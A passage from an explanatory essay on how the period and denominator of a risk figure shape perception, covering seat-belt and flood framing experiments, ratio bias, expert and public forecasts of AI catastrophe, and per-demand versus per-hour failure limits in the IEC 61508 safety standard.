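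Causation is a more serious problem for microlives. The hazard ratios come mainly from observational studies, in which people who eat more vegetables may also smoke less, earn more or differ in ways nobody measured. Spiegelhalter accepted that adjusting for known differences may not remove all the differences between groups, and that comparing groups doesn't show what would happen if one person changed a habit. He wrote that, without randomised evidence, people should not casually claim that changing a behaviour takes years off someone's age. The microlife supposedly gained from a first alcoholic drink is a good reason for that caution, since other health authorities say any amount of alcohol carries some risk.

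People can make the same mistake with micromorts. British figures give about 170 micromorts for a caesarean and 120 for a vaginal birth. A reader of the *Plus* article asked whether a woman whose doctor advises a caesarean because of complications should therefore refuse. She can't tell from these figures, because women who have caesareans are more likely to have already had complications.

Whole numbers of microlives also look more exact than they are. The calculation assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant from age 35 until death, and starting at 25 or 45 changes the results by about 20 percent. Spiegelhalter called the estimates very approximate and intended them for "rough but fair comparisons" by the public. An error of 20 percent hardly matters for that purpose, but it would matter to someone deciding between two habits that each take away about one microlife.

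Adding up several habits introduces further error, because their effects may overlap. Spiegelhalter checked this against a British study of smoking, alcohol, inactivity and poor diet. Multiplying the four separate hazard ratios gave 3.99, close to the 4.04 the researchers estimated for people with all four habits. He therefore thought it might sometimes be reasonable to offset a drink with some exercise, but combining figures from unrelated studies is less reliable.

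The evidence that such units change behaviour is mixed. In one trial, 14 percent of smokers who learned their "lung age", the age at which their lung function would be normal, quit, compared with 6 percent of the others. An earlier study of 144 smokers cast doubt on whether lung age motivates people to quit, and other researchers suggested that smokers with a normal lung age might become less inclined to stop.

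## Experiments on per-occasion and long-run framing

Psychologists have run experiments that keep the hazard fixed and change only the period or the denominator, for example by describing the risk of either one car trip or a lifetime of trips. People often judge the same risk differently in the two versions, but which version seems worse varies between experiments.

### One trip or 40,000 trips

In the 1970s, most Americans knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that this was because the risk on any single trip was too small to worry about. They estimated that 1 in 3.5 million person-trips by car ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Almost every trip therefore ends safely, which reinforces the habit of not wearing a belt. Safety officials consider the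 same risk across 163 billion trips a year, which implies about 47,000 deaths. Slovic and colleagues thought that drivers and officials each had some justification for their view.

One proposal was to describe the risk of car travel over a lifetime instead of per trip. Someone who makes 800 car trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 in all, with about a 1 percent chance of dying in a crash and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury.

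To test the idea, the researchers recruited 79 people through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. Most were students, and the median age was 21. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to read the risks per trip and the other 38 to read the risks over 40,000 trips.

| Response | Risk per trip | Risk over 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the information to change their belt use | 10% | 39% |
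| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The two groups had given similar answers beforehand about how often they wore belts and how well belts worked. But besides changing the period, the researchers told the first group that the effort of wearing a belt "is unlikely to be repaid" and the second that it "is likely to be repaid". These arguments could have caused some or all of the difference. When participants later saw both versions, 80 percent found the one based on 40,000 trips more convincing, but the arguments could have affected that result too.

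An earlier experiment gave Slovic and colleagues another reason to expect the longer period to work. People playing a farm management game could insure against five natural hazards, each with the same expected loss and a $500 premium. Only 33 percent insured against a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, enough to make them lose the farm, while 73 percent insured against a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980. If people mostly ignore low probabilities, stating a risk over a longer period could make them notice it. The researchers reported that lengthening the period led people in their laboratory to insure against rare threats.

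Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, applied the idea to floods. In two of their three studies, people who read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read about the risk over one year. For a house at the edge of an American high-risk flood zone, the risk is 1 percent over one year and 26 percent over 30 years. Keller and colleagues were mainly interested in fear, whether it came from past experience or from the experiment itself. They argued that fear makes a hazard come to mind more easily, so two homeowners may react differently to the same figure if only one has lived through a flood.

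### "Every day" or "every year"

Writers who want to alarm their readers sometimes shorten the period instead. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, which discusses Slovic's work on seat belts, compares nearly 45,000 road deaths in a year to a full passenger jet crashing every day.

In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) tested this kind of wording on American undergraduates. In each study, half the participants read that a hazard affects "a significant number" of people every day, and the other half read that it does so every year. All participants then estimated their own risk from 0 to 100. The heart disease study also had versions about "tomorrow" and "a year from now", which the table leaves out.

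| Study | Participants | Own risk, "every day" | Own risk, "every year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis (glandular fever) | 46 | 22 | 5 |
| Mobile phone radiation | 64 | 68 | 26 |
| Heart disease, people "succumb" | 153 in the whole study | 56 | 42 |
| Heart disease, people "avert" it | Same study | 34 | 42 |

In the mononucleosis study, students who read "every year" put their own risk at 5 and the average undergraduate's at 21. Those who read "every day" gave 22 and 26, so the daily wording largely removed the belief that they were safer than other people. In the phone study, people who read the yearly wording had stronger intentions to learn more when the suggested precautions were easy than when they were difficult, but difficulty made no difference with the daily wording.

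Chandran and Menon propose that people picture near events concretely and distant events abstractly, so "every day" makes a threat feel closer. This would also explain the last row of the table, where "every day" makes good news feel closer and lowers the perceived risk, although the good-news wording generally had weaker effects.

However, the two wordings don't describe the same risk. If "a significant number" means 1,000 people, the daily version describes 365,000 cases a year and the yearly version 1,000. When Chandran and Menon asked participants how they had understood the phrase, those who had read "every day" inferred that a larger share of people was at risk. That inference is reasonable and could account for much of the effect. Chandran and Menon mention two further studies in which equivalent numbers produced the same pattern, but didn't publish those results in the article.

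Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, used explicit numbers and found the opposite. They gave 48 Australian students the number of deaths from 11 causes, such as 100 cancer deaths a day or 36,500 a year. Each student rated the risk to the average Australian from 0 to 25 in one format, then returned about a week later to rate it in the other. The average rating was 14.5 for deaths per year and 13.2 for deaths per day, and all 11 causes had higher average ratings in the yearly format. Printing either the number or the period in bold at the start of the sentence made no difference.

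Switching from the daily to the yearly format multiplied every number by about 365 but added only 1.3 points to the average score. By comparison, cancer, which killed 100 times as many people as AIDS, scored 9.5 points higher than AIDS in the daily format. The students therefore either allowed for most of the change in period or relied on what they already knew about each cause.

Even a modest effect could reverse a ranking if a leaflet gave daily deaths for one hazard and yearly deaths for another. Diabetes killed about eight times as many people as AIDS, and the students rated it as riskier when both figures were daily or both were yearly. But AIDS at 350 deaths a year scored 11.6, while diabetes at 8 deaths a day scored 11.4, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

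Thirty students gave higher average ratings to the yearly format and 18 to the daily one, and large differences in both directions were more common than expected by chance. Bonner and Newell suggested that people less comfortable with numbers may pay more attention to the words "day" and "year", but they did not test this.

### How people add up contraceptive failures

The experiments above gave people a finished figure. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, asked people to work out the long-run risk themselves, by judging the chance of avoiding pregnancy over time with various contraceptives. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reports that only half the participants realised that this chance keeps falling. The others thought it would stay the same, rise, or go up and down.

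Participants who knew that the chance of avoiding failure falls over time often underestimated how fast it falls. Participants also overlooked that a small difference in short-term risk can become a large difference in long-term risk. For example, if two methods have annual failure risks of 1 percent and 3 percent, their cumulative risks differ by 2 percentage points after one year and by about 17 after ten.

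McCloy and colleagues also describe four studies by Doyle (1997), who asked about both contraceptives and natural hazards. In one problem, a house had a 0.5 percent chance of damage each year. For periods from a month to 50 years, some participants estimated the chance of no damage, which falls as the period gets longer, while others estimated the chance of damage at least once, which rises.

| Participants who did not see that the chance... | Contraceptives | Natural hazards |
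|---|---|---|
| of escaping harm keeps falling | 50% | 25% |
| of harm at least once keeps rising | 28% | 16% |

Many people underestimate long-run risk because they don't realise that it accumulates. People who do realise this can overestimate it instead. Doyle's participants most often estimated the chance of being harmed at least once by multiplying the annual risk by the number of years, which gives too high a figure. Some gave answers above 100 percent, and others abandoned the method when it produced such answers.

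Other research also suggests that people make the first kind of error. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985), participants estimated the chance that three independent events would all happen. That chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely event, but fewer than half the participants consistently respected this limit, and on average participants greatly overestimated the combined probability. Staying safe for three years likewise requires three safe years, so a person who makes the same mistake will underestimate the danger.

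Ela (2017), summarising earlier research, writes that young adults tend to overestimate the risk of pregnancy from one act of unprotected sex but underestimate it for repeated acts. Correcting only a young woman's estimate for one act might therefore make her less worried about a year of unprotected sex, a risk she may already underestimate.

McCloy and colleagues ran two experiments on ways to improve people's estimates. Stating the problem as "80 out of 100 people" instead of "80% of people" did not reliably improve accuracy. Estimates improved when the wording let people focus on the relevant group of cases, which suggests that the difficulty is working out which cases to count.

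### Larger numbers and the "1 in X" format

An experiment by Yamagishi (1997), which Bonner and Newell summarise, varied the denominator and not the time period. Participants read how many people out of either 100 or 10,000 die from various well-known causes. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 (12.86 percent) than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, or ratio bias. People focus on the number of deaths and take too little account of the size of the group.

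Denominator neglect is usually only partial. Bonner and Newell also describe a study in which Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006) asked people to choose between medical treatments that carried a risk of death. Participants who saw deaths per 100 patients would accept one treatment until its risk reached 37.1 percent. Those who saw deaths per 1,000 would accept it only up to 17.6 percent, about half the risk. If the second group had ignored the denominator completely, they would have stopped at about 37 deaths per 1,000, or 3.7 percent.

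In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Pighin and colleagues found that people judged a risk to be greater, and worried about it more, when it was written in a form such as "1 in 12" than when it was written as "10 in 120", even though the second form has a larger number of cases. One possible reason is that readers of "1 in 12" easily imagine themselves as the one person affected.

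In a 2014 article, Sirota and colleagues repeated the test five times and found no statistically significant effect in three of the experiments. They then pooled their results with the original ones, which gave 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. The pooled data still showed an effect, but it was smaller than the first experiments had suggested. The groups differed by 0.42 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the "1 in X" version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 62 percent of the time.

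A comparison between "1 in 100" and "100 in 10,000" therefore combines two effects that push in opposite directions. Finding no difference between the two formats doesn't show that format is irrelevant, because the effects may have cancelled out.

### Misjudged accumulation or a bigger number

There are two main explanations for why a risk seems worse when stated over a longer period. People may misjudge how a risk per trip or per year accumulates, so the long-run figure gives them information they could not have worked out. Or they may react to the size of the number, and 33 percent is a bigger number than 1 in 100,000. In the seat-belt and flood experiments, both explanations predict more concern about the longer period, so neither experiment can distinguish between them.

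The size of the displayed number must have had an effect of its own in Yamagishi's experiment, because no risk accumulates when the denominator changes from 100 people to 10,000. The contraception experiments isolate the other explanation, that people misjudge how risk accumulates. Shaklee and Fischhoff's participants were given no long-run figure and had to estimate one themselves, and half of them got even the direction of the change wrong.

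Bonner and Newell's experiment is harder to classify. It shows that a larger number can outweigh the closeness of "every day". But students may also have given the daily figure a lower rating because they underestimated how many deaths 100 a day adds up to in a year.

Both effects exist, but it remains to be determined how much each contributes when someone reads a lifetime risk. A researcher could test this with an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. One group could see the seat-belt risk as 286 deaths per billion trips, and another as 11 deaths per 1,000 people who each take 40,000 trips. The first group should worry more if people react mainly to the displayed number of deaths, and the second should worry more if people mainly fail to see how the risk accumulates.

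### Concern, behaviour and accuracy

Most of these experiments measured what people said about a risk, not what they did. Slovic and colleagues asked whether participants expected to wear seat belts more often, and cautioned that the new attitude might not last, because each safe trip without a belt would again reinforce not wearing one. Chandran and Menon asked about intentions to see a doctor or sign up for a newsletter. Some studies of ratio bias come closer to real choices by paying participants to choose well. According to Bonner and Newell, payment may reduce the number of poor choices but doesn't eliminate the bias. Most of the samples were also small groups of students, who may find percentages easier than the general public does.

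A stronger reaction to one version doesn't make that version more accurate, as the two seat-belt statements show. Suppose a belt halves the risk of death, and a road victim loses 41 years of life, the average that Graham and Vaupel used. Wearing the belt then adds about three minutes of life expectancy per trip. If fastening it takes five seconds, the time gained is about 37 times the time spent. Over 40,000 trips, the belt adds about 86 days and fastening it takes about 56 hours, which is the same ratio. The statement that belts weren't worth the effort on a single trip was therefore wrong.

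Long-run figures can also mislead if they add up the harm but not the benefits. A 33 percent chance of a disabling injury sounds like a reason not to drive when it is presented without the benefits of 50 years of driving, such as getting to work and visiting friends.

In *The Inconvenient Public*, Fischhoff and Merz point out that two equivalent questions about the size of a risk can produce estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude. One researcher could therefore conclude that the public underestimates a hazard, and another that it overestimates the same hazard. They also note that describing a risk as doubled can make it seem much worse than saying it rose from one in a million to one in half a million, although both descriptions are honest. They suggest that the only fair approach may be to present both and let people decide which better fits their view.

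## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe by year, by century and without a date

Respondents to surveys about AI catastrophe estimate the risk themselves, with no record of past events to check their figures against, so the wording of the question can change the estimate. In the seat-belt and flood experiments, researchers gave people a figure and recorded their reactions.

### What a stated probability leaves open

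"A 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" is a risk metric only if the reader knows which outcome counts, over what period, and on what conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly calls extinction forecasts uninformative without their period and assumptions.

The outcomes that experts are asked to forecast differ enormously in severity. A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. Many surveys ask about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would include a future where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, used a much lower threshold, giving more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, another common definition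 of catastrophe, would be about 800 times as deadly as one that killed a million people.

The period a forecast covers can be changed or omitted when the forecast is reported. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The text of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives that period correctly, but its summary uses "this decade" and its headline gives no period. If "this decade" ends in 2030, the summary shortens ten years to about four. At a constant rate, a 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year over ten years, but about 2.5 percent a year over the shorter period.

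The conditions attached to a forecast can change the estimate even more. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose someone agrees with him, but thinks there is an even chance of such measures and that they would cut the risk to 10 percent. That person's overall estimate would be 40 percent.

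Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the next 100 years. He started from a chance of about 1 in 2 that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive in that time. If only AI of that kind could cause the catastrophe, his estimate implies a 1 in 5 risk once someone builds it. Both 10 percent and 20 percent would then be consistent with his view, but the second figure assumes that such AI is built. He also assumed that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce the danger. Without them, he thought the total existential risk from all causes would be about 1 in 3 this century instead of 1 in 6.

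### Prominent estimates by period

| Period | Who | Probability and outcome | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Marcus Williams, 2026 | 70%, extinction | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| 5 years | Panel of 272 experts, 2025 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks, catastrophic outcomes such as a million deaths | Business as usual |
| 10 years | Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10%, extinction | None |
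| 10 years | Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10%, AI kills all humans | None |
| Before 2050 | Three Swedish mathematicians, 2026 | 60–80%, extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | None |
| Before 2100 | 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Median 25%, extinction or permanent disempowerment | None |
| 100 years | Toby Ord, 2020 | 10%, existential catastrophe | Serious efforts to reduce risk |
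| No date | Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20%, "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| No date | Dario Amodei, by 2025 | 10–25%, catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None |
| No date | Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | About 50%, extinction | None |
| No date | Neel Nanda, 2026 | At least 10%, extinction | None |

Several of these people hedged. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called his own figure absurdly high (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The wordings for Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Amodei, who heads Anthropic, come from *An International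 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers, the mathematicians gave the most pessimistic answers. Others thought the risk was low, or refused to estimate it because too little is known (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, 2026).

For one person and one outcome, the probability can only rise as the period gets longer. The table shows no such pattern, with 70 percent for three years and 10 percent for a hundred. The estimates evidently depend more on who made them and what conditions they assumed than on the period. The most extreme estimates are too far apart for any change of period to reconcile. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an estimate of 99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of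 deep learning, considers the probability effectively zero.

Some warnings include neither a probability nor a date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Converting that into a yearly risk would require guessing both the probability and the date.

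### The same survey with and without a time limit

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 2023 survey in full. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues, and each was randomly assigned one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An earlier version of the paper gives the wording of each question.

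| What the question asked about | Share of respondents | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | About half | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | About a quarter | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |

With a 100-year limit, the median was the same and the mean was slightly lower, at 14.4 percent compared with 16.2 without the limit. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come this century, which would fit their forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Or respondents may have paid little attention to the period, as people often do with denominators. Asking randomly assigned groups about 10, 100 and 1,000 years would help show which explanation is right.

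The second question asked about extinction from losing control of AI, and its median was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and should have had similar views. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

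The doubling also exaggerates the difference. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If most people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once that share passes half.

The size of the increase over time also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. AI Impacts collected its next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. For the question without a date, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, so the new median depends on a very small majority, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

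Questions about when advanced AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by fixed dates, and others for the year at which it would reach fixed probabilities. The 50 percent point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. The 50 percent date was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, although the two sound nearly the same. An analyst who dated the extinction risk by the arrival of such AI could therefore place it in the middle of this century or early in the next.

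### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) avoided some of these ambiguities by fixing both the outcomes and the dates. Its 2022 tournament had 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular hazards, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They debated for months and could earn money by persuading one another.

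In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the tournament distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. These were the median forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
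| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.3 | 4.3 | 9.9 |

The two groups disagree more about the near future if the analyst measures the ratio between their forecasts, but more about the distant future if the analyst measures the difference in percentage points.

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction. They gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. They gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction, about five times their figure of 0.074 percent for nuclear war. They apparently thought that a nuclear war would leave survivors but that an AI catastrophe might not. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3 percent.

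Debate hardly narrowed the gap between the groups, and their disagreement about AI was the largest in the tournament. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Participants can understand other people's opinions well and still be wrong about the hazard.

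In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were about 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon the harm would come, although the broader set of outcomes also helped to narrow the gap.

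The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026, it again asked about AI killing at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Insider.gr. Using the same outcome makes the answers easier to compare with those from 2022. Bloomberg judged that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high. Portfolio reports that on questions about progress, the public expected less than the experts in 71 percent of the panel's forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 percent.

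### Percentages or "1 in X"

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

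| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Whether the public appears more worried than the superforecasters also depends on the answer format. The superforecasters answered in percentages, and their estimate was 0.38 percent. The public's estimate was 2 percent, about five times as high, when given in percentages, but more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' when given in the other format.

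The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. People who see that the risk of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000 may use that figure as a guide when choosing X in "1 in X". A percentage scale may push people toward higher estimates, because they rarely think to write 0.000003 percent. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same examples and vary only the format.

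In experiments by Pighin and colleagues, the "1 in X" format made a risk seem larger. This is compatible with the graduates' results, because the participants in those experiments judged a number they were given, whereas the graduates had to produce one.

It is unclear how far the effect extends to experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected it to be weaker among experts with considered views and among superforecasters used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still change estimates several hundredfold. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researcher survey also lists the worry that people who write "5%" may mean something far smaller.

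Some polls describe risk in words rather than numbers. Kommersant (2026) reports on a *Politico* poll of 2,100 American adults in September 2026, in which 17 percent called the risk of AI destroying humanity almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate. Headlines combined these groups into 63 percent who see a real risk. A careless reader could mistake this share of people for a probability.

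### Turning a century into a year

People often convert a century risk to a yearly one by dividing by 100. Ord's 10 percent for AI becomes 0.1 percent a year, or 0.105 percent using the exact formula. Both methods assume a constant hazard rate. Many forecasters reject that assumption for AI because they expect the danger to cluster around one transition, when AI first exceeds human abilities. Bostrom calls this kind of danger a step risk.

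The next table keeps Ord's total at 10 percent and changes only when the risk falls. The yearly figures are hazard rates.

| When the risk falls | Risk in each dangerous year | Risk over the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 100 years | 0.105% | 1.05% |
| All in years 1 to 10 | 1.05% | 10% |
| All in years 31 to 40 | 1.05% | 0% |

Concentrating the risk in one decade multiplies the yearly figure by ten for that decade and reduces it to zero for every other. Someone who used Ord's estimate to judge next year's danger could therefore justifiably report 1 percent, 0.1 percent or zero. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that his numbers should show "the right order of magnitude", but converting them to yearly figures can easily lose even that limited precision.

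Hinton's 10 percent risk for a decade would compound to 65 percent over a century if it applied to every decade, but the risk over the century could stay at about 10 percent if his figure applies only to the decade in which AI overtakes people. In that case, he and Ord could hold the same belief, although converting both figures to yearly averages makes Hinton look ten times as pessimistic.

If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe stayed constant at any level above zero, a catastrophe would be certain over unlimited time. A researcher who answers "5 percent" to a question with no date must therefore expect the risk to fade or end. Dividing that 5 percent by 100 to get a yearly risk assumes a 100-year deadline and a constant rate, neither of which the researcher proposed.

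The tournament has forecasts for three dates, which allows a rare check on the constant-rate assumption. The risk added between two dates gives an average yearly rate for that period. The rates below start from the end of 2022.

| Period | AI experts, per year | Superforecasters, per year |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.24% | 0.036% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.15% | 0.028% |
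| Constant rate implied by the 2100 figure | 0.16% | 0.028% |

Spreading the forecast risk through 2100 evenly across the years overstates the risk through 2030 by a factor of about 4 for the experts and 22 for the superforecasters. Both groups put the highest rate between 2030 and 2050, but they also left considerable risk for later. The combined forecasts could spread risk over the century even if each forecaster expected a single dangerous decade, because they might disagree about which one. The rates are approximate because the median forecasts for different dates may come from different people.

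### Beliefs about the risk and the risk itself

The surveys are good evidence that concern about AI catastrophe is common among AI researchers. AI Impacts argues that this was worth establishing because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried. Only about 15 percent of those invited responded in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But the invitations didn't mention extinction, and in 2023 the researchers who had thought least about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median, 5 percent. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

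Selection matters more in smaller samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of a talk at Harvard, and the median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 percent band. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, had to pick from bands, and was asked about "unimpeded" AI development, so the difference from the researchers' 5 percent doesn't have a single cause. Nanda's and Irving's estimates come from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

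Someone can believe AI has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster and still worry more about misinformation, particularly if the disaster seems decades away. Portfolio describes another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer.

Critics have also objected to the questions themselves, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A deeper limitation is that agreement between respondents is evidence about the hazard only if they have some independent way of knowing about it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' undated question and got a median of 10 percent, but warned that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls. People also read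 those polls, so their answers may not be independent either. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and advise against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right many times, which nobody can do with extinction. The tournament's organisers plan to check whether people who forecast well for 2024 and 2030 also do well for 2050, but that will test their judgement on other events. Even reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 97.9 percent and the experts 88 percent, so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

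## Safety standards per demand, per hour and per reactor-year

Engineers who write safety standards choose the denominator before they set a limit. A forecaster can say "10 percent" without stating the period, but a manufacturer can't check a valve against a risk threshold (the level above which an activity must not proceed) without knowing whether the threshold is per use, per hour or per year.

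### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable.

The denominator depends on how often the function has to act. A car's airbag may have to work once in the car's life, so the useful figure is the chance that it fails then. Steering is in use whenever the car moves, and its failure is immediately dangerous, so the useful figure is its failure rate. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), the corresponding measures in the standard are the average probability of dangerous failure on demand and the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour.

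| Integrity level | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

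The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts a function in the low-demand column if it has to act no more than once a year. Another manufacturer, Omron, also requires that demands come no more than twice as often as the tests that check whether the function still works (*What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?*).

The limits in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year. For a function that has to act exactly once a year, the two scales therefore roughly agree. For rarer demands, the integrity level doesn't show how often accidents happen, because:

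accidents per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand

Suppose plant A's shutdown valve fails on 1 in 200 demands (level 2), and plant B's on 1 in 2,000 (level 3). If plant A needs its valve once in 50 years and plant B once a year, plant A has an accident every 10,000 years on average and plant B every 2,000, so plant B has five times the accident rate despite its better valve.

Designers use the same equation in reverse. If they can tolerate one accident in 10,000 years and expect a demand every five years, the valve may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 demands. A separate control system that handles nine in ten of those demands would relax the requirement to 1 in 200, and the valve could drop from level 3 to level 2.

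The same part can also have different levels on the two scales. A fault in a rarely used valve stays hidden until the next test or demand. If faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and tests are T hours apart, a fault stays hidden for about T ÷ 2 hours on average, so the chance of finding the valve broken is about λT ÷ 2. With two faults per million hours, the chance is 1 in 114 (level 2) if the valve is tested every year and 1 in 57 (level 1) if it is tested every two years. In continuous use, the same fault rate is level 1 however often the part is tested.

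### One in a billion per flight hour

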